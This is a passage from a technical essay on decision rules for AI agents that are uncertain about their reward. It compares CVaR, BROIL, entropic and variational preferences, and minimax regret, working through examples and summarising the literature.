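So CVaR is maxmin expected utility over a set of distributions built from one posterior and the number q. The caps also limit the influence of far-fetched hypotheses. A hypothesis with a posterior probability of zero stays at zero, so the impossible disaster that paralysed the ε-contaminated agent has no effect. At q = 0.2, a hypothesis with probability 0.001 can rise to 0.005, which is enough to affect the decision if the loss is enormous but not if it is ordinary.

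The equivalence also allows two interpretations of q, which lead to the same choices. The agent may trust its posterior but be averse to tail risk, or it may suspect that the posterior understates the probability of some hypotheses by a factor of up to 1/q.

### Coherent risk measures

Many risk measures besides CVaR are linked to maxmin. In 1999 Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen and colleagues proposed four conditions that a sensible measure of financial risk should satisfy, and called such a measure *coherent*. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, states the conditions for costs. For scores, where higher is better, they require that the score is monotone, that it shifts and scales with a policy's values, and that the sum of two policies' values scores at least as high as the sum of their scores. The function I in the proof of the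 Gilboa–Schmeidler theorem has the same properties, so the same argument shows that every coherent score is a lowest expected value over some set of distributions. *Decision-making under risk* (Ruscitti, Dubey and Laguzzi, 2023) derives this from five axioms close to Gilboa and Schmeidler's. Those axioms don't determine the set, so the paper adds a sixth, which specifies the positions that the agent finds at least as good as zero. An agent that uses CVaR specifies these positions by choosing q, and accepts a policy if its expected value is non-negative under every permitted reweighting.

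VaR violates the condition on sums, so it can penalise hedging. Suppose hypotheses A and B each have probability 0.04. One policy earns −100 under A, another earns −100 under B, and each earns 10 otherwise. At q = 0.05 both policies have a VaR of 10, because the probability of the loss is below q. An even mixture of the two earns −45 under either A or B, which have a total probability of 0.08, so its VaR is −45. CVaR ranks the mixture higher, at −45 compared with −78 for each policy alone.

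### Which tail?

So far the tail has contained reward hypotheses, and V(π, r) is already an average over chance outcomes. Much of the literature on CVaR in reinforcement learning puts chance outcomes in the tail instead, and some of it combines the two.

Suppose two reward hypotheses are equally probable. Under either one, policy A earns 0 or 10 on the toss of a coin. Policy B always earns 10 under one hypothesis and always earns 0 under the other. In a single run, each policy has an even chance of earning nothing, so the CVaR of the total reward at q = 0.5 is 0 for both. The CVaR over reward hypotheses is 5 for A and 0 for B. The difference matters if the agent will run the policy many times, because A's coin tosses then average out, whereas B may earn 0 every time. If there is only one run and a loss would be irreversible, the overseer may care about the coin toss as much as about which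 hypothesis is true.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, use a single CVaR to cover both uncertainty over hypotheses and chance. In their setting the agent knows the reward function but not how the environment responds to its actions. They prove that the adversary can divide its factor of 1/q between hypotheses and chance. At q = 0.1, for example, it can make a bad hypothesis five times as probable and an unlucky run under that hypothesis twice as probable. The adversary can also leave the probabilities of chance outcomes unchanged and reweight only the hypotheses, so this combined CVaR is never higher than the CVaR over hypotheses.

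One of Rigter and colleagues' tests is a betting game. The agent starts with 10 units and bets up to 10 in each of six rounds, without knowing the odds, which are probably in its favour. A planner that maximised expected reward averaged 59.4 but finished with nothing in the worst 3% of runs. At q = 0.03, their method almost always finished with the original 10. At q = 0.2, it averaged 46.8 overall. In the worst fifth of runs it averaged 20.1, about two standard errors above the expected-reward planner's 17.1.

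Another planner in the test used CVaR at q = 0.03 but replaced the unknown probability of winning with its average, 10/11. It too finished with nothing in the worst 3% of runs. Under the prior that Rigter and colleagues used, the chance of losing six rounds in a row is about 1.9%, but fixing the probability of winning at 10/11 lowers it to about one in 1.8 million. An agent would make the same mistake with rewards if it averaged its reward hypotheses into r̄ before applying CVaR to the outcomes, because averaging discards its uncertainty about the goal.

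Descriptions of the tail can be misleading too. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines CVaR over possible models of the environment and explains it as doing well in the least likely models, but the formula averages over the models in which the policy does worst, which may be quite probable. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that improves the worst fraction of responses, as scored by a learned reward model. This gives no protection if the reward model is wrong.

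*RACER* (2024), a paper on fast driving by a robot car, measures how much disagreement among an ensemble's networks adds to tail risk. It compares the average CVaR of the networks' separate predictions with the CVaR of all the predictions pooled. If one network predicts 10 with certainty and another predicts 0 with certainty, the average CVaR at q = 0.5 is 5 and the pooled CVaR is 0. Neither network predicts any chance variation, so the gap of 5 comes entirely from their disagreement.

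A designer also has to decide whether to apply CVaR to the whole run or at each step. In Rigter's example, each of two steps has a good and a bad outcome, equally likely, and the two worst of the four possible runs have losses of 4 and 2. At q = 0.5, the worst half of the runs has an average loss of 3. Taking the worst half at each step assumes two bad outcomes in a row and gives 4. The step-by-step version is more cautious, but an agent that applies CVaR to the whole run may want to abandon its original plan midway. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR at each step to a posterior over both rewards and dynamics. Ordinary repeated planning updates then converge, because each one shrinks the remaining error by the discount factor.

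### BROIL

Brown and colleagues applied the hypothesis tail to reward learning in 2020, in a method they named BROIL, after the title of their paper. It maximises

λ · E[V(π, r)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_q[V(π, r)]

The objective includes the mean because CVaR ignores everything outside the tail. If the moderate policy earned 600 under r1 instead of 6, its CVaR at q = 0.2 would still be −0.5, and the agent would still do nothing. Brown and colleagues warn that an agent concerned only with the tail can become absurdly cautious, like a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. When two policies have the same CVaR and one dominates the other, a positive λ also makes the agent prefer the dominating policy, provided it earns more under some hypothesis with positive probability. In the running example at q = 0.2, the agent does nothing for λ below about 0.11, takes the moderate policy up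 to about 0.87 and takes the bold policy above that.

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula turns the problem into a linear program much like the one for maxmin. As before, u contains the policy's discounted action frequencies, and r̄ is the posterior mean reward:

maximise λ · u·r̄ + (1 − λ) · [σ − (1/q) Σ_i p_i z_i], subject to

z_i ≥ σ − u·r_i and z_i ≥ 0 for every hypothesis r_i

and the same flow conditions as in the maxmin program

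Each z_i measures how far the policy's value under r_i falls short of σ. The program is practical for problems of moderate size. Brown and colleagues solved a gridworld with 3,600 cells in about two minutes on a laptop, given the reward posterior.

Their factory example has four stages of machine ageing, and at each stage the policy can replace parts or do nothing. They drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and set q = 0.01, so the 20 worst determined the CVaR. At λ = 1 the policy never replaces parts. At λ = 0 it always replaces them in the oldest machines and does so at random in the two middle stages, as a hedge, because both replacing parts and doing nothing have uncertain costs. Intermediate values of λ gave a much better tail for a small loss of expected value.

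In the other experiment, a robot saw one demonstration in a gridworld with red and white cells. The demonstrator kept to white cells and headed for the exit, but never visited the top right corner, so the robot couldn't tell how bad a short cut from there across red cells would be. With 2,000 posterior samples and q = 0.05, the policy for λ = 1 took the short cut. The policy for λ = 0, the most cautious setting, also crossed one red cell. White cells probably have a cost too, which would make a long detour across them risky. When Brown and colleagues instead scored each policy by its gain over the demonstrator, which moves the zero point to the demonstrator's value, the λ = 0 policy avoided red cells completely.

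BROIL had a better mean and tail than both a maxmin method and a method that ignores risk. The comparison with maxmin is weak evidence, because Brown and colleagues ran that method without specifying which features are desirable, information it was designed to use.

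## Smooth ambiguity and entropic rules

CVaR ignores whatever lies outside the tail, and the Hurwicz rule ignores everything between a policy's extremes. A smooth rule counts a policy's value under every hypothesis but makes the low values count for more. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed the best-known version. For an agent with a posterior P over reward hypotheses, it becomes

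score(π) = Σ_r P(r) · φ(V(π, r))

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the agent maximises expected reward. If φ is concave, so that it flattens as values rise, a loss under one hypothesis hurts the score more than an equal gain under an equally probable one helps it.

This is enough to explain Ellsberg's three-colour urn. Suppose a player thinks the urn holds either no black balls or 60, with equal probability, and let φ be the square root of the chance of winning. The bet on red wins with probability 1/3 in both cases. The bet on black wins with probability 0 or 2/3, which the player values the same as a known 0.17 chance of winning, so the player prefers red. The bet on red or yellow wins with probability 1 or 1/3, which is equivalent to a known chance of 0.62. The bet on black or yellow wins with probability 2/3 in both cases, so the player prefers it, and the same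 beliefs therefore produce both of the usual choices.

### Beliefs, caution and the exponential case

Klibanoff and colleagues derive the rule from three assumptions. First, the agent maximises expected utility when it knows the odds. Second, it also maximises expected utility when it bets on which hypothesis is true, though perhaps with a different utility function. Third, it values a policy as it would a bet that pays, under each hypothesis, the sure amount the policy is worth under that hypothesis. φ captures how the two utility functions differ. A concave φ means the agent dislikes not knowing which hypothesis is true more than it dislikes an ordinary lottery.

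The smooth rule is attractive because it separates beliefs (the posterior) from caution (φ), so a designer can hold the posterior fixed and vary φ. Under maxmin, a designer may widen the set C because the evidence is weaker or because they want more caution, and a reader can't tell which from the set alone.

Observing the two separately, though, requires seeing the agent bet on which hypothesis is true. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that the bet can be on any event tied to a hypothesis, such as "expert A is the best informed". Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, instead derive the rule from ordinary choices, for the special case in which the decision maker believes that data can reveal the true probabilities. An analogous condition may fail for rewards, since no amount of behaviour can distinguish r from −r without assumptions about how people err.

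Most choices of φ have an awkward side effect, which Klibanoff and colleagues illustrate with a logarithm. A sure 0.18 beats an even chance of 0.1 or 0.3. If we add 50 to every value, the uncertain option wins, because the logarithm is almost straight at that height. They prove that only a straight line or an exponential φ avoids such reversals. The cautious exponential is φ(x) = −exp(−x/θ), and converting its average back into units of reward gives the *entropic* rule:

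score(π) = −θ log E[exp(−V(π, r)/θ)]

### An adversary who pays for distortion

A quite different argument leads to the same formula. Imagine an adversary who can replace the posterior probabilities p_i with any weights w_i, but pays θ for each unit of KL divergence between them. If the policy is worth v_i under hypothesis i, the adversary minimises

Σ w_i v_i + θ Σ w_i log(w_i/p_i)

Let Z = Σ p_i exp(−v_i/θ) and consider the weights w*_i = p_i exp(−v_i/θ)/Z. Rearranging gives v_i = −θ log Z − θ log(w*_i/p_i). If we substitute this into the adversary's objective, it becomes

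−θ log Z + θ Σ w_i log(w_i/w*_i)

The last sum is also a KL divergence, so it is never negative and equals zero only when w = w*. The adversary therefore picks w*, and the minimum is −θ log Z, which is the entropic score.

| θ | Bold | Moderate | Nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.78 | 4.05 | 0 | Bold |
| 10 | −1.49 | 3.56 | 0 | Moderate |
| 1 | −17.70 | −1.70 | 0 | Nothing |

As θ falls, the agent switches from the bold policy to the moderate one at θ ≈ 38, and then to doing nothing at θ ≈ 1.8. At θ = 10, the adversary facing the bold policy raises the probability of r3 from 0.1 to 0.64. This lowers the expected value from 5.2 to −10.14, and adding the entropy penalty of 8.65 gives −1.49. Against the moderate policy, the adversary raises the probability of r3 only to 0.21, because r3 does less damage there.

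### What happens at the limits

As θ grows, distortion becomes too expensive and the score approaches the posterior mean. For large θ,

score ≈ mean − variance/(2θ)

and if V has a Gaussian distribution across the hypotheses, this is exact. (It is also one way to justify penalising disagreement in an ensemble of reward models.) With a skewed posterior the approximation can be poor. For the bold policy at θ = 10 it gives 1.31, when the true score is −1.49.

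The approximation can also break monotonicity, which the exact entropic rule never does. At θ = 1, the approximation is the same half-variance penalty that rejected a policy offering a free gain in the discussion of dominance. The entropic rule gives that policy a value of 0.92 and accepts it.

If the adversary puts all the weight on the policy's worst hypothesis, which has probability p, it incurs a penalty of θ log(1/p). The score therefore lies between the policy's lowest value and that value plus θ log(1/p). As θ falls to zero, the two bounds meet, and the agent follows Wald's rule over the hypotheses that have positive posterior probability. Klibanoff and colleagues prove a similar limit for smooth rules in general.

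A weakness of this penalty is that it grows only logarithmically as a hypothesis becomes less probable. Suppose a fourth hypothesis has a probability of 0.001, and the moderate policy is worth −1,000 under it. At θ = 10, the adversary incurs a penalty of only 69 for moving all the weight there, so the policy's score drops to about −931. Its expected value drops by only about 1, and its CVaR at q = 0.2 by about 5, because CVaR limits how far any probability can rise. Hypotheses that the evidence rules out completely don't affect an entropic agent, but ones that it nearly rules out can affect the agent greatly. The designer would have to estimate very small posterior probabilities accurately or cap the rewards.

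Caution also depends on the size of the stakes. Dividing every reward by four has the same effect on choices as multiplying θ by four, so an agent with θ = 10 would then take the bold policy. That seems sensible for a vacuuming robot, where little is at stake. But unlike ε and q, θ has no meaning until somebody fixes the unit of reward.

### Multiplier and variational preferences

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced the entropic rule to macroeconomics around 2001 under the name *multiplier preferences*. Their decision maker has one model of the economy and suspects it is only approximately right. The adversary is a device for finding policies that still work if the model is somewhat wrong.

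Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, gave this rule a foundation in axioms by placing it in a larger family. A *variational* agent scores a policy by

min_W { E_W[V(π, r)] + c(W) }

where c(W) is the charge for replacing the posterior with the distribution W. Several of the rules discussed so far differ only in that charge:

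| Rule | No charge | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | W equal to the posterior | infinite |
| Maxmin expected utility | W in the set C | infinite |
| CVaR | no probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q | infinite |
| Entropic | W equal to the posterior | θ times the KL divergence |

*A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (Laeven and Stadje, 2023) describes maxmin as treating every distribution in its set as equally plausible, whereas a variational agent can treat some as more plausible than others. This flexibility requires weakening certainty independence. Adding the same constant to every value still can't change a ranking, but rescaling the values can.

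A designer could also set a fixed limit on the adversary's KL divergence instead of penalizing it. The rule is then maxmin over a KL ball, so scaling all the rewards does not change the agent's choices. For each policy, some θ in the penalized rule typically gives the same worst-case weights as the limit, but that θ differs from policy to policy.

A designer can choose θ using the work of Strzalecki, who gave axioms specifically for multiplier preferences and showed how to measure their parameters from observed choices. Suppose a policy is worth 0 or 10, depending on which of two equally probable hypotheses is true. If the least guaranteed value an overseer would accept in exchange for the policy is 3.80, then the overseer's θ is 10.

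### Using the rule in practice

The entropic score is smooth and concave in the policy's action frequencies, so an agent can improve its policy in small steps without getting stuck at a local peak, if it adjusts those frequencies directly. Each step follows the direction that would raise expected reward under the adversary's weights w*, so the agent can compute those weights, improve the policy as if they were its beliefs, and repeat. The rule also rewards hedging. In the earlier example, where one policy is worth 8 and −2 and the other −2 and 8, each scores 1.80 at θ = 10 and an even mixture scores 3.

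*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* applies this method to a posterior over possible environments, but its experiments give the rule little support. In a gridworld, the cautious and neutral agents behaved almost identically. In an option-pricing task, the agent with θ = 1,000 was too cautious, while those with θ = 100 and θ = 10 behaved much like an ordinary agent. Under the formula, a higher θ should make the agent less cautious, so noise or incomplete training probably explains the difference.

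Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, had better results with a smooth rule, reporting good accuracy and stability. But these were ordinary prediction problems, where the uncertainty is about the data distribution and the predictor doesn't search for actions that exploit errors in its own objective.

### Do diminishing returns already give enough caution?

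The smooth score is an expected value of φ(V), so it resembles expected utility, but the two treat chance differently. In the previous section's comparison, policy A's 0 or 10 depended on a coin toss and policy B's on which hypothesis was true. If the agent applies the exponential to the total reward of each run, with θ = 10, both policies score 3.80. If it applies the exponential to V, as the smooth rule requires, A scores 5 and B scores 3.80. The choice between the two rules therefore depends on whether ignorance about the goal deserves more caution than a coin toss with the same odds.

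Stuart Armstrong argues that ordinary expected utility is enough to deal with *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a proxy to become a worse guide to the real goal once somebody optimises it. For example, an overseer wants either paperclips or staples, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and an agent has 100 units of metal. If value is proportional to the metal used, the agent makes only paperclips. If value grows with the square root of the metal, the agent spends about 69 units on paperclips and 31 on staples, even though its attitude to ambiguity hasn't changed.

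In a larger example from Armstrong (2018), *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, an agent divides a budget of 1,000 among 1,005 variables, with diminishing returns on each. It knows five variables that people care about. It also knows that people care about 100 of the other 1,000, but not which 100. An agent that maximises only the five known variables spends 200 on each and nothing on the rest. An agent that maximises the expected average of all 105 variables people care about spreads its budget more widely, but still spends almost nothing on "stiff" variables, which take 40 times as much of the budget to raise.

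Armstrong then changes the utility function to the *lowest* of the 105 variables, on the grounds that human values are fragile and losing any one part of them could be terrible. With only a few stiff variables, the agent gambles that people don't care about them. Once there are about 40, people almost certainly care about at least one, and the agent raises every variable. The agent still maximises expected utility, but it acts cautiously because of the minimum in its utility function, since diminishing returns alone weren't enough to protect the stiff variables.

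Knowledge about the proxy can have a similar effect. In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), Armstrong writes the true objective as the proxy plus an error. If the error is as likely to be positive as negative, it averages out and the agent maximises the proxy. If the agent also knows that maximising the proxy does worse than some default policy, the error no longer averages out and the agent behaves differently. A commenter objects that the agent may find another policy that exploits the proxy in a way this knowledge doesn't cover. Armstrong agrees that one piece of information can't do much.

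Armstrong makes his most general claim in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). Anyone who prefers a worst-case rule presumably has a reason to expect it to work better, and he argues that the designer can build that reason into the utility functions and their probabilities. The agent can then weigh the danger against other things. An agent that follows a hard minimum can't do this, so if one essential variable is already negative, it may give up any amount of other value for a tiny chance of repairing it. Armstrong admits that he hasn't fully proved the claim, and that the comparison is a little unfair because he designed the average with more care than the minimum.

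The opposing view is that the probabilities are more precise than they should be. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, survey a literature on beliefs that no single prior can express. Abram Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, makes a similar argument about learned objectives. A prior programmed into a machine is unlikely to match anybody's considered beliefs, and updating it doesn't guarantee that its errors shrink. Averaging many slightly wrong utility functions may just produce another slightly wrong one. Maximizing the average can also push the true function to its minimum. If all the functions have the same range, only a weight above one half on the true one guarantees that this won't happen.

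Armstrong replies that the threshold of one half assumes value is roughly proportional to resources. If value falls steeply when something important disappears, the agent will usually avoid that loss even at a low weight. I think he is right, provided the agent's utility functions actually include the steep fall. If the designer knows that the overseer's values are fragile, the utility function is the natural place to record that, and adding a concave φ would count the same caution twice.

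Diminishing returns sometimes make doubt about the probabilities harmless, but they don't provide a general way to choose under that doubt. Suppose the probability of r3 in the running example is anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25, with r1 still twice as likely as r2. With the entropic rule at θ = 10, the moderate policy is best from about 0.02 to 0.44, which covers the whole range. At θ = 100, the best choice changes from bold to moderate at about 0.13, so it still depends on a probability that the agent can't justify.

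A worst-case rule is easier to justify when something selects against the agent. One commenter on Armstrong's 2021 post imagines an opponent who lays landmines where a vehicle is most likely to hit them. The driver can't treat the mines' positions as random and has to work out the opponent's best strategy, which means looking for the worst distribution. An agent that searches through many policies can create a similar problem, because the search favours policies that its posterior overrates. Neither side has an answer if the list of hypotheses leaves out something the overseer cares about, as Armstrong says.

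The entropic formula is compatible with both positions, but they imply different ways of setting θ. If θ describes the overseer's taste for caution, it should stay fixed as evidence accumulates. If θ describes distrust of the posterior, it should rise as the agent gains good reasons to trust its probabilities.

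## Minimax regret

The rules so far score a policy by its own values. Minimax regret scores it by how far it falls short of the best the agent could have done. The *regret* of a policy under a hypothesis is

regret(π, r) = max_π′ V(π′, r) − V(π, r)

and the agent picks the policy whose largest regret over the hypotheses is smallest. Leonard Savage suggested the rule in 1951, in a review of a book by Wald. As Dominitz and Manski (2025) recount in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, he objected to the pessimism of looking only at worst cases.

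In the running example, the best available value is 10 under r1, 4 under r2 and 0 under r3.

| Policy | r1 | r2 | r3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Moderate | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

The agent takes the moderate policy, and no mixture of the three has a largest regret below 4.

Minimising average regret instead of maximum regret is equivalent to maximising expected reward. The expected regrets are 2, 3.1 and 7.2, and they differ by exactly as much as the expected values do, because the best achievable value under each hypothesis doesn't depend on what the agent picks. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) covers the cases between average and maximum regret, where the agent minimises its largest expected regret over a set of distributions. For the ε-contaminated set, this largest expected regret is (1 − ε) times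 the expected regret plus ε times the largest regret. The agent then switches from bold to moderate at ε ≈ 0.064, just as the maxmin agent does, but it never switches to doing nothing.

### The cost of doing nothing

Unlike Wald's rule, Savage's rule counts the 10 that the overseer misses if r1 is true and the agent does nothing.

*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) shows how maxmin and minimax regret can lead to different choices. A planner knows people's average welfare under the status quo, on a scale from 0 to 1, and knows from a vote how many would be better off under a new policy, but not by how much. A maxmin planner keeps the status quo whatever the vote, because the new policy could always turn out worse. A minimax-regret planner adopts the new policy if the share of people who prefer it exceeds that average. For example, a 60% vote is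 enough if average welfare is 0.5.

Minimax regret also favours diversifying when the planner can give different people different treatments. Manski's *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives a formula for dividing people between two treatments whose average benefits lie within known bounds. Suppose treatment A is worth 0 for certain and treatment B is worth anything from −4 to 6. A maxmin planner gives everyone A. The largest possible regret is 6 if everyone gets A and 4 if everyone gets B. The formula assigns 60% of people to B and the rest to A, which limits the regret to 2.4 whether B turns out better or worse than A.

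Dominitz and Manski like minimax regret because a policy's largest regret is its greatest distance from the optimum. They don't claim that the rule is more intelligent than the alternatives, because they think decision theory doesn't rank criteria that way. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) points out that in treatment choice, regret also treats the two possible mistakes alike. It measures each by the probability of picking the wrong treatment times the resulting loss, whereas conventional hypothesis tests put a fixed limit on one kind of mistake. Maxmin can fail to rank the options in such problems, but *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) proves that minimax regret can be just as uninformative when the aim is to improve a quantile of the outcomes, such as the median, rather than their average.

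A hypothesis under which every policy does equally badly has no effect on maximum regret. If a fourth hypothesis made all three policies in the running example worth −50, they would tie under Wald's rule. But each would have a regret of 0 under that hypothesis, so an agent minimizing maximum regret would still take the moderate policy.

A drawback of minimax regret is that it also penalises missing gains that exist only under mistaken hypotheses. The loophole policy from the Hurwicz discussion is worth −1 under r1, r2 and r3, but 60 under a stray hypothesis that has a posterior probability of 0.001 and agrees with r1 on the other policies. Its largest regret is 11. The other three policies have regrets of 50, 54 and 60 under the stray hypothesis, so the agent exploits the loophole. It would do so if the loophole were worth anything above 17 under that hypothesis. Using an ε-contaminated set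 at ε = 0.1 raises this threshold only to about 76. The far-fetched disaster that stopped the maxmin agent from acting also stops this one.

### When the menu changes

A policy's regret depends on which other policies are available. Suppose the agent gains a fourth policy, worth −20 under r1, −20 under r2 and 15 under r3.

| Policy | r1 | r2 | r3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
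| Moderate | 4 | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 4 | 15 | 15 |
| Newcomer | 30 | 24 | 0 | 30 |

An agent that has to pick a single policy switches from the moderate policy to doing nothing when the new policy is added, even though it doesn't pick the new policy. The new policy adds 15 to the regret of every older policy under r3, so the choice between the moderate policy and doing nothing now depends only on r3, where doing nothing is 4 points better. The moderate policy's 6-point advantage under r1 no longer affects the choice, although r1 is six times as probable.

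If the agent can randomise, the result is arguably worse. The mixture that minimises maximum regret, at about 12.7, runs the moderate policy two thirds of the time and the newly added policy one third, even though the added policy performs terribly under hypotheses with a total probability of 0.9.

A defender of Savage's rule can reply that forgone options are relevant. If r3 is true and 15 was on offer, an agent that earned 0 served its overseer less well than if 0 had been the most anybody could get. This reply is convincing when somebody has to make up the shortfall. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) interprets worst-case regret as the most compensation a policymaker might owe, and a new option can raise that amount. The new option might also be evidence about the reward function. If the overseer built the equipment that the option needs, r3 may be likelier than the agent thought,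 but then the agent should update its posterior, which any rule that uses probabilities can take into account. If neither applies, the moderate policy and doing nothing each give the overseer exactly what they did before, and the switch is hard to defend.

A designer can avoid the problem by fixing the standard of comparison in advance. Brown and colleagues did this by scoring each policy by its gain over the demonstrator, whose performance doesn't change when another policy becomes available. The drawback is that the agent isn't penalized for missing gains that the demonstrator also missed.

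### Milnor's comparison

The standard comparison of these rules is *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951), which appeared in print in 1954. The mathematician John Milnor wrote each problem as a matrix with a row for each policy and a column for each state of the world, here a reward hypothesis. He compared four rules that use no posterior: Wald's, Hurwicz's, Savage's and the *equal-probability* rule, which averages each row as if all the hypotheses were equally likely. (Hurwicz had characterised his own rule slightly earlier, with axioms he credited to Herman Chernoff, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*.)

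| Axiom | Equal probability | Wald | Hurwicz | Savage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering: the rule ranks all policies, without cycles | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetry: the names of policies and hypotheses don't matter | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Strong domination: a policy that is better under every hypothesis ranks higher | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Continuity: rankings survive in the limit as values change gradually | yes | yes | yes | yes |
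| Linearity: rescaling or shifting the whole matrix changes nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Convexity: an even mixture of two equally good policies is at least as good as either | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Column duplication: listing a hypothesis twice changes nothing | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Column linearity: adding a constant to one column changes nothing | yes | no | no | yes |
| Row adjunction: a new policy doesn't change how the old ones rank | yes | yes | yes | no |
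| Special row adjunction: the same, if the new policy beats all the old ones under no hypothesis | yes | yes | yes | yes |

No rule can satisfy the whole list. Suppose one policy is worth 10 under hypothesis A and 0 under B, and another is worth 0 under A and 10 under B. By symmetry they tie. If we list A twice, their values become (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10), and by column duplication they still tie.

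Under these axioms, moving an amount t from one column of a policy to another leaves the policy equally good. By row adjunction, we can compare the policy before and after the move without looking at any others. By column linearity, we can subtract whatever the two versions have in common, which leaves (t, 0, 0) against (0, t, 0), and these tie by symmetry. We can therefore spread each policy's total evenly, which turns (10, 10, 0) into about 6.7 in every column and (0, 0, 10) into about 3.3. By strong domination the first policy is better, which contradicts the tie between them.

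Each rule avoids the contradiction by giving up at least one of the argument's axioms. The equal-probability rule depends on how finely the hypotheses are divided, and Savage's ranking of two options can depend on which other options are available. Wald's and Hurwicz's rules violate column linearity, which requires that a bonus the agent receives under some hypothesis, whatever it does, not affect its choice. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) present this axiom as "bonus invariance".

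For reward learning, column linearity is a strong point in Savage's favour. Comparison data leave open a constant in each reward function, and potential shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount. Suppose we add 25 to all the values under r3. The lowest values become 4 for the bold policy, 3 for the moderate one and 0 for doing nothing, so an agent that follows Wald's rule goes from doing nothing to the bold policy. The regrets don't change at all. (Rescaling a single column does change them.)

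### Computing regret and reducing it with questions

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply the rule to an agent that knows only upper and lower bounds on its rewards. They define minimax regret in three stages. With u(π) for a policy's discounted action frequencies, as before:

R(π, r) = max_π′ [u(π′) · r − u(π) · r]

MR(π) = max_r R(π, r)

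MMR = min_π MR(π)

We can picture an adversary who sees the agent's policy, then chooses a reward function and a rival policy that earns more reward under it. If the minimax regret is 3, no policy can beat the agent's by more than 3 under any permitted reward function.

The calculation is easy for a finite list of reward hypotheses. The agent finds the best achievable value for each r_i, then minimises z subject to best value(r_i) − u · r_i ≤ z for every i, with the same flow conditions as in the maxmin program. The problem is NP-hard for a continuous range of rewards. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) cites Xu and Mannor (2009) for this result. The adversary chooses the reward and the rival policy together, and the regret contains their product. Solving the problem one step at a time doesn't help, because the adversary could then use a different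 reward function at each step.

Regan and Boutilier's method keeps a short list of pairs, each a reward function and the value of its best policy, and uses a linear program to find the best policy against that list. It then searches for the pair that gives this policy the most regret and adds it to the list. These steps repeat until no pair gives the policy more regret than those already listed, which means the policy is optimal. The search needs a binary variable for every state and action, so the exact method is practical only for small problems. Letting those variables take fractional values is much faster and produced an average error well under 10% in the minimax regret.

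Oh and Kim speed up a different step. The adversary can always choose its rival policy from those that are optimal for some permitted reward function. These policies divide the space of rewards into regions, and their algorithm moves from each region to its neighbours until it has listed them all. This was orders of magnitude faster than an earlier method, but the number of such policies can be enormous.

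An agent can also use regret to decide which questions to ask. In the running example, ruling out r3 would reduce minimax regret to 0, because the bold policy is best under both r1 and r2, while ruling out r2 would leave it at 4. Regan and Boutilier use questions of the form "is the reward for this action here at least 3?", where the number is halfway between the current bounds on that reward. One strategy is to ask about the reward with the widest bounds. The other is to multiply the width of each reward's bounds by how often the agent's policy or the adversary's rival policy would take the action, and ask about the reward with the largest product.

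They tested both strategies on 20 random problems, each with 10 situations and 5 actions, which gave 50 unknown rewards. With the second strategy, the largest regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, and the policy was close to optimal after fewer than 50. The combined width of the bounds on the rewards was still 67.8% of its original size, so most of the uncertainty remained. The first strategy reduced the width to 15.6% but lowered regret more slowly.

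They also simulated the allocation of computing resources between two servers, with 900 unknown rewards. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, and the agent had asked about only 12% of the rewards. When the agent used maxmin to choose its policies and questions, it asked about 68% of the rewards and ended up with worse policies. The simulated overseers always answered correctly, so the question counts are optimistic for people, who find it hard to put numbers on their preferences.

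### Preparing more than one policy

Sometimes the agent has to prepare its policies in advance but will learn the truth just before it acts. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rescue team that trains for several possible layouts of a disaster area. The team can't rehearse a separate plan for each layout, so it prepares a few and picks the most suitable one on arrival.

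In the running example, the best single policy is the moderate one, with a largest regret of 4. An agent that can prepare two policies doesn't need that policy. It can use the bold policy under r1 and r2 and do nothing under r3, which reduces its largest regret to zero.

Lutz and colleagues found a similar pattern in six kinds of test problem. Adding a second policy always reduced regret more than adding any later one, and in two of the six it eliminated regret. Most of these problems involve uncertainty about the environment, though the maintenance problem has uncertain costs. For reward learning, the result applies only if the overseer can settle the question before the agent starts.

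They also prove that finding even one policy is NP-hard when the agent can't randomise or use its history and the environments may have different dynamics. Their algorithm searches over ways to group the environments and over policies for each group, and discards sets of candidates that can't beat the best solution so far. With one policy and a five-minute limit, it proved its answer optimal in 9 of 13 cases, compared with 3 for an earlier exact method.

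### Training on high-regret situations

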